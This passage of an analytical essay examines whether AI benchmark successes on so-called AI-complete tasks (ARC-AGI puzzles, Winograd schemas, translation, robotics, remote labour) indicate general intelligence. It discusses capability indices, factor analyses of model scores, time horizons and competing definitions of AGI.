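The same researchers tested GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with the digits in the grids replaced by symbols such as "?" and "#". This doesn't change the puzzles, but accuracy fell substantially on both sets, probably because the model had trained on many ARC puzzles in the usual format. A secret test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still be trained on other puzzles in the same format.

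A follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested whether five models could use the rules behind puzzles from the public ARC-AGI-1 training set in several ways. Besides solving each puzzle, the model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five extra tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar ordinary scores, but Gemini was about 21 points ahead on the combined measure.

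Some of this drop is arithmetic, as with scoring Winograd schemas in pairs. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time, but there is no human score for comparison. The researchers checked only that at least one colleague could produce the right output grid. Most people can't write a Python program, so they would fail the first of the five tests however well they understood the rule.

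The paper also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The mistakes themselves are more informative than the 21% figure, because they show that models can fail on puzzles whose rule they can write down.

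*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency more directly by generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. The best of the open models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either found a puzzle's rule or didn't, the two figures would be about equal. If Qwen's correct answers were spread randomly over the grids, it would get all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles. The result is between these extremes, which suggests that models often use a rule that works for some grids and fails for others.

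These experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026 or fairly small open ones, often with limited reasoning, so we can't infer from them how Astra would do. But they show that a model can score 85% or 90% on ARC-AGI-1 even when much of its understanding is fragile.

### What a pass would confirm

ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it released ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that saturating the benchmark would not prove general intelligence. It reasons that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. It describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence, and is already considering what the next version should test.

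One can object that if a low score means a system isn't generally intelligent, and a high score means the test was too narrow and needs replacing, no result could count in a system's favour. This looks like the AI effect. Scores near zero at release are also less informative than they seem, because they partly result from the designers choosing tasks that are easy for people and hard for current systems.

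ARC Prize has a reasonable defence. Passing a test can be necessary without being sufficient, as with the eye test for a driving licence. Chollet also listed ARC's weaknesses in 2019, before any machine did well on it, and suggested an interactive version as an improvement. The move to games was legitimate by the standard set out earlier for fair corrections. The idea of a residual gap also implies that it would count as confirmation if designers tried hard to find new tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and failed.

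Passing a version of ARC-AGI can still change people's minds about particular questions. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even when it solved a game, but Astra showed that this was wrong.

But the results on the first two versions are a reason not to read much more into a pass. In both cases, a model did very well on one version and then scored below 10% in its official test on the next. To find out whether ARC-AGI-3 is different, researchers would have to do the study that Chollet said was missing in 2019, by checking whether systems that score well on ARC-AGI-3 also do well on a wide range of other tasks.

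## Whether the abilities arrive together

If general intelligence is only a short step beyond any AI-complete task, machines should have gained the abilities on the list at about the same time, or the early successes should soon have led to the rest. The table's last column describes the whole task, which is always broader than the benchmark.

| Task | Who called it AI-complete | Human level on a benchmark | First system to reach it | Fresh or altered items | The full task in late 2026 |
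|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Yampolskiy | 2025 | General-purpose, with a persona | Held in 15-minute games and in Finnish | No long test with expert interrogators yet |
| Common sense (Winograd schemas) | Bostrom, reporting a common view | 2019, nearly | Narrow | Mostly held on unpublished schemas, fell on newer sets | No accepted test covers it |
| Reading and inference | Shapiro, Bostrom | 2018–2021 | Narrow | Fell sharply | Good on short inferences, unclear on long texts |
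| Translation | Yampolskiy's list, after Bar-Hillel's argument | 2018 for sentences, 2024–2025 for documents in many languages | Narrow for sentences, general-purpose for documents | The 2018 result failed on whole documents | Often level with agency work, not shown to match carefully checked work |
| Word senses | Researchers in the 1990s | 2020 | Narrow | Fell on harder sets, where later models did better | Nearly solved when models use their own words |
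| Object recognition | Shapiro, for vision taken broadly | 2015 or 2020, depending on the baseline | Narrow | Fell 11–14 points on new photographs | Models fail many puzzles that adults find easy |
| Driving | Musk, for "a large part" of AI | No benchmark, but fewer crashes than average drivers | Narrow | Not applicable | Five urban areas, with remote help |
| Housework | Shapiro, for robotics | Not yet | None | Simulated scores fell from 95% to below 30% | About half of awkward chores in late 2025 |
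| Programming | Yampolskiy (AI-hard) | Unknown, because nobody measured people | General-purpose models lead | Fell 6–14 points after renaming | Models still fail many large jobs |
| Visual analogy puzzles | Some writers, for Bongard problems | December 2024, against the average person | General-purpose | Fell to 3% on the next set, which later models mastered | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |

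Of the tasks in the table, word-sense disambiguation is the closest to being solved. On the others, machines either have not matched people on a benchmark or have matched them on a much narrower task than the one intended. Scores also usually fell when testers changed the items. The Turing test is the main exception, but testers have tried few variations on it.

The rows differ most clearly in which kind of system passed first. Narrow systems were first on every benchmark that machines passed by 2021. General-purpose models were first on the Turing test and the ARC puzzles, and they lead in programming. No general-purpose model was good enough to compete before 2020, so the dates explain this pattern just as well as the idea that only the later tasks need breadth.

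### From specialists to general models

As recently as 2023, specialised systems usually did better than ChatGPT on individual language tasks. In *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*, Jan Kocoń and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 25 such tasks and found that its results were on average about 25% worse than those of the best specialised systems.

General-purpose models have since taken the lead in translation, caught up in distinguishing word senses, and begun to compete in robotics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported substantial progress on robotics tests. In one of these tests, RoboDojo, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026)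 gives RoboDojo scores of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic ran this test itself, in simulation, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could wash a greasy pan. But Anthropic says the model's skill extends to robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on. If so, this is some of the best evidence for the development claim, because an ability acquired for other purposes carried over to the task where machines lag most. A year earlier, by contrast, an ordinary vision-language model had completed none of Physical Intelligence's awkward chores.

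Real robots have much further to go. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even under tightly controlled conditions. Over the past half-century, robots have become able to do, on average, about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. At that rate, they would need about 34 years to become able to do half of what is left. The average mostly reflects the decades before language models, so it is a poor forecast, but it doesn't suggest that success with language has quickly brought success with physical work.

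Models' programming ability is uneven in a similar way. When Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) appeared in July, the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch, working for up to weeks at a time. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was already 94%.

### How long the short step has taken

By the table's dates, networks matched the usual human baseline for naming objects about 11 years ago, the one for the Winograd schemas seven years ago, and the one for SuperGLUE almost six years ago. If general intelligence has still not arrived, and a "very short step" means five years or less, the development claim fails for all three benchmarks.

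A defender can reasonably reply that none of these benchmarks captured the real task, but this makes the claim that the abilities arrive together hard to test. Either none of the full tasks has been solved, or the first was solved so recently that the others could still follow soon enough to fit the claim.

If progress on one task brings progress on the rest, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on most others. Checking this is a more direct test of the idea behind the claim.

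### A single scale for capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which places every model's capability, *C*, and every benchmark's difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* stresses that the size of a point depends on the modelling assumptions. A rise from 150 to 160 therefore need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 160 to 170.

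The formula cannot represent a model that is good at mathematics and bad at vision. If many models were like this, its predictions would be poor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predictions are very good across 39 benchmarks.

The same post uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a good guide to its rank in another.

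Other researchers have found an even stronger common factor, usually on narrower sets of tests:

- Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests. Their sample had 591 models.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, for 156 models and 10 benchmarks.
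- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90%, for 19 models and five benchmarks.

The first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40–60% of the variance in scores among people. By this measure, language models have a stronger general factor than people do.

These percentages are largely another way of stating how strongly the tests correlate. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

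(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

so five unrelated tests give 20%, and five tests with a correlation of 0.71 give about 77%. Including more varied tests usually lowers the average correlation. That may be why Epoch AI's share is lower than the others, since its collection includes games, video and computer use as well as text. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores, which makes its share harder to compare.

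Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors rather than one, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension explained the largest share of the common variance, 33%, and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Factors this strongly correlated could share a higher-order general factor, so the disagreement with Ilić and Gignac is smaller than it looks. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which cannot reveal an ability that none of them measures.

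### Why models trained alike improve together

Part of the common factor comes from the passage of time. Models from 2025 are better than models from 2020 at almost everything, so a sample that includes both will show strong correlations between any two benchmarks. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. Krakauer estimated how fast each score rose over the years and subtracted that trend, which reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. That is still high, so models that are good for their date on one benchmark tend to be good for their date on the others.

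Krakauer also suggests that the common factor has weakened since companies began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from early 2023 to early 2024 and 64% among those from late 2024 onward. But the second figure comes from only four models, and random numbers in a sample that small would give a share of roughly 60% on average. The 64% is therefore no evidence of either a general factor or its decline. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

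Even a strong factor that remained after every correction would not show that the tasks require one another. For example, ten companies could train models on one set of exercises for chess and another for cookery, two skills with no overlap. If richer companies bought more of both sets, the models' chess and cookery scores would correlate almost perfectly. But a company that bought only the chess exercises would get a model that was excellent at chess and couldn't cook.

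Epoch AI's post on its index describes this as the difference between a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation. On the deep explanation, success on all the tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves performance on every task. On the contingent explanation, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores look roughly the same either way. The development claim depends on the deep explanation. If the contingent one is right, each further ability takes its own data and work, so reaching human level at translation does little to bring the next ability closer.

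The post finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The second-largest component, after the general one, separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's models. Claude models did relatively well at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents. This component is only borderline significant, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries is perhaps better evidence. They would have less reason to pay for that data if learning one skill also gave a model the others. Fable 5.2's results with simulated robots support the deep explanation, provided that the model had little relevant training.

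For the system claim, the choice of models matters more than the cause of the correlation. All of these studies compare only language models. A chess engine, Waymo's driving software and a translation-only model would each score high on one test and zero on many others, and adding enough systems like these would greatly weaken the correlations. The general factor describes how companies have recently built models. These studies can't show that narrow systems are impossible, because they leave such systems out.

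Including people in the comparison would cause a similar problem. People did far better than GPT-5.5 at following ropes and counting patches on ActiveVision, but GPT-5.5 would easily beat most people on tests of academic knowledge. No single scale of ability can account for both results. Tasks that are easy for one model are mostly easy for the next, but they aren't necessarily easy for people.

Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had found general *achievement*, meaning what a system has learned, because they saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The distinction is still useful, but their evidence is old because the models they studied date from 2023 or earlier, before the large gains on ARC-AGI.

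### An uneven profile

Correlations between scores describe how models compare with one another, but not whether any model has the full range of human abilities. A model could rank first on every test and still be far below people on some of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." It divides this into ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, following the standard psychological theory of human intelligence.

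| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and writing, one of the original AI-complete areas, but zero for storing long-term memories. If these scores are right, a system can read and write like an educated adult without having general intelligence in this sense. Seven of the ten abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the other three, including storing long-term memories, did not.

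The 57% total is an average, so a high score in mathematics can offset a zero for long-term memory, even though skill in mathematics doesn't make up for an employee forgetting each day what happened the day before. The zero may also be partly due to the software around the model, as some low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were, since a harness that saves notes between conversations could supply some long-term memory. The profile describes GPT-5, which is more than a year old, and the weak areas may have improved a good deal since.

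### Paid work on a computer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests combinations of abilities on real jobs. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

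At first, the best system managed this for 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe reports that in Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Some of this rise came from better conditions. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it was good enough. But these conditions are unlikely to explain most of the sixteenfold increase, and models with similar setups have differed widely in their results.

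If a second professional of equal skill did the same projects, evaluators would probably judge some of that work worse than the original, so human level on this test is below 100%. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that it is 41% of the way to human level, and the leaderboard has no score for a second professional to compare it with. The index also leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing directly with clients, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole professions.

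Checking the work also required abilities that models lacked. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and models are bad at operating 3D software.

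### Time horizons

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do, where length is the time skilled people take. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results gives a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though it later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

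A single horizon is a sensible summary only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This holds fairly well in areas such as coding. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates rose slightly as projects got longer. Models failed at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software may therefore have no meaningful horizon across remote work as a whole.

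Epoch AI's staff have looked for the same kind of gap in their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% in October 2026. Hong (2026) then tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee, even though they included the top two models on the Capabilities Index. One research organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the result illustrates how a model can lead on general capability and still lack something that ordinary jobs need.

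### Whether current models already qualify

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their case. They propose three levels of increasingly demanding evidence in place of a single test:

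- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that leading models have reached the first two. The third isn't necessary for general intelligence, because few people reach it and we don't deny that the rest are generally intelligent.

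The best point in favour of this argument is that it holds models to the same standard as people. A person doesn't have to be good at everything to be generally intelligent, and a blind person who can't drive still is. Lists of what models can't do should therefore not settle the matter, unless general intelligence requires the missing abilities.

Its main weakness is the assumption that we can assess models the way we assess people. When a person wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can safely infer that they can also learn a board game, follow a rope in a picture and remember tomorrow what they did today, because these abilities nearly always come together in people. GPT-5's profile and the visual tests show that they do not in models, so a few impressive achievements are much weaker evidence of a model's other abilities.

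*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which can set very different standards. In a modest sense, a system has general intelligence if it isn't confined to one kind of problem, and most current models meet that standard. "Artificial general intelligence" often means a machine that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and Hong's results count against current models meeting that standard. The post suggests that the question itself may be a bigger problem than any step in the argument.

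GPT-5 falls well short of the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, whose co-authors include Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* agrees that the definition rules out the systems of 2025, because it requires parity across the full range of abilities. But it also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

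That ambiguity matters for an older objection from the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat. In *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020), he argued that AI systems solve problems that people have already put into a suitable form, and that general intelligence must include finding and formulating problems. Most benchmarks can't test for that ability, since every item comes with instructions. Some informal evidence counts against his objection. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. Mollick set the goal, but the model found the problem to work on, considering 22 ideas and choosing a service for equipment sales staff. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

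Mollick defines general intelligence as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His definition leaves out the physical world and dealing with people. Many would include both, and general intelligence in that broader sense would require at least better robots.

A higher standard for general intelligence makes the system claim easier to refute. By the definition that Marcus co-authored, GPT-5 is a counterexample, because it reads and writes at the level of an educated adult without being generally intelligent. Sceptics like him must either give up the system claim for reading or deny that GPT-5 can really read. By the standard in the *Nature* comment, a model that reads that well may already have general intelligence, so GPT-5 no longer refutes the claim.

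The choice of definition matters only when the counterexample is a general-purpose model, as with the Turing test, reading, programming and the ARC puzzles. It makes no difference for naming objects in photographs or driving in Phoenix, because nobody thinks an image classifier or Waymo's software has general intelligence. Small translation models lack it almost as clearly.

The *Nature* comment also gives the system claim less support than one might expect, because Chen and colleagues count adequate conversation and expert problem solving as evidence of general intelligence. Saying that systems that do both well are generally intelligent therefore only repeats their standard. Independent confirmation would have to come from abilities that played no part in the judgement, such as housework or following a rope, and models have been weakest at these.
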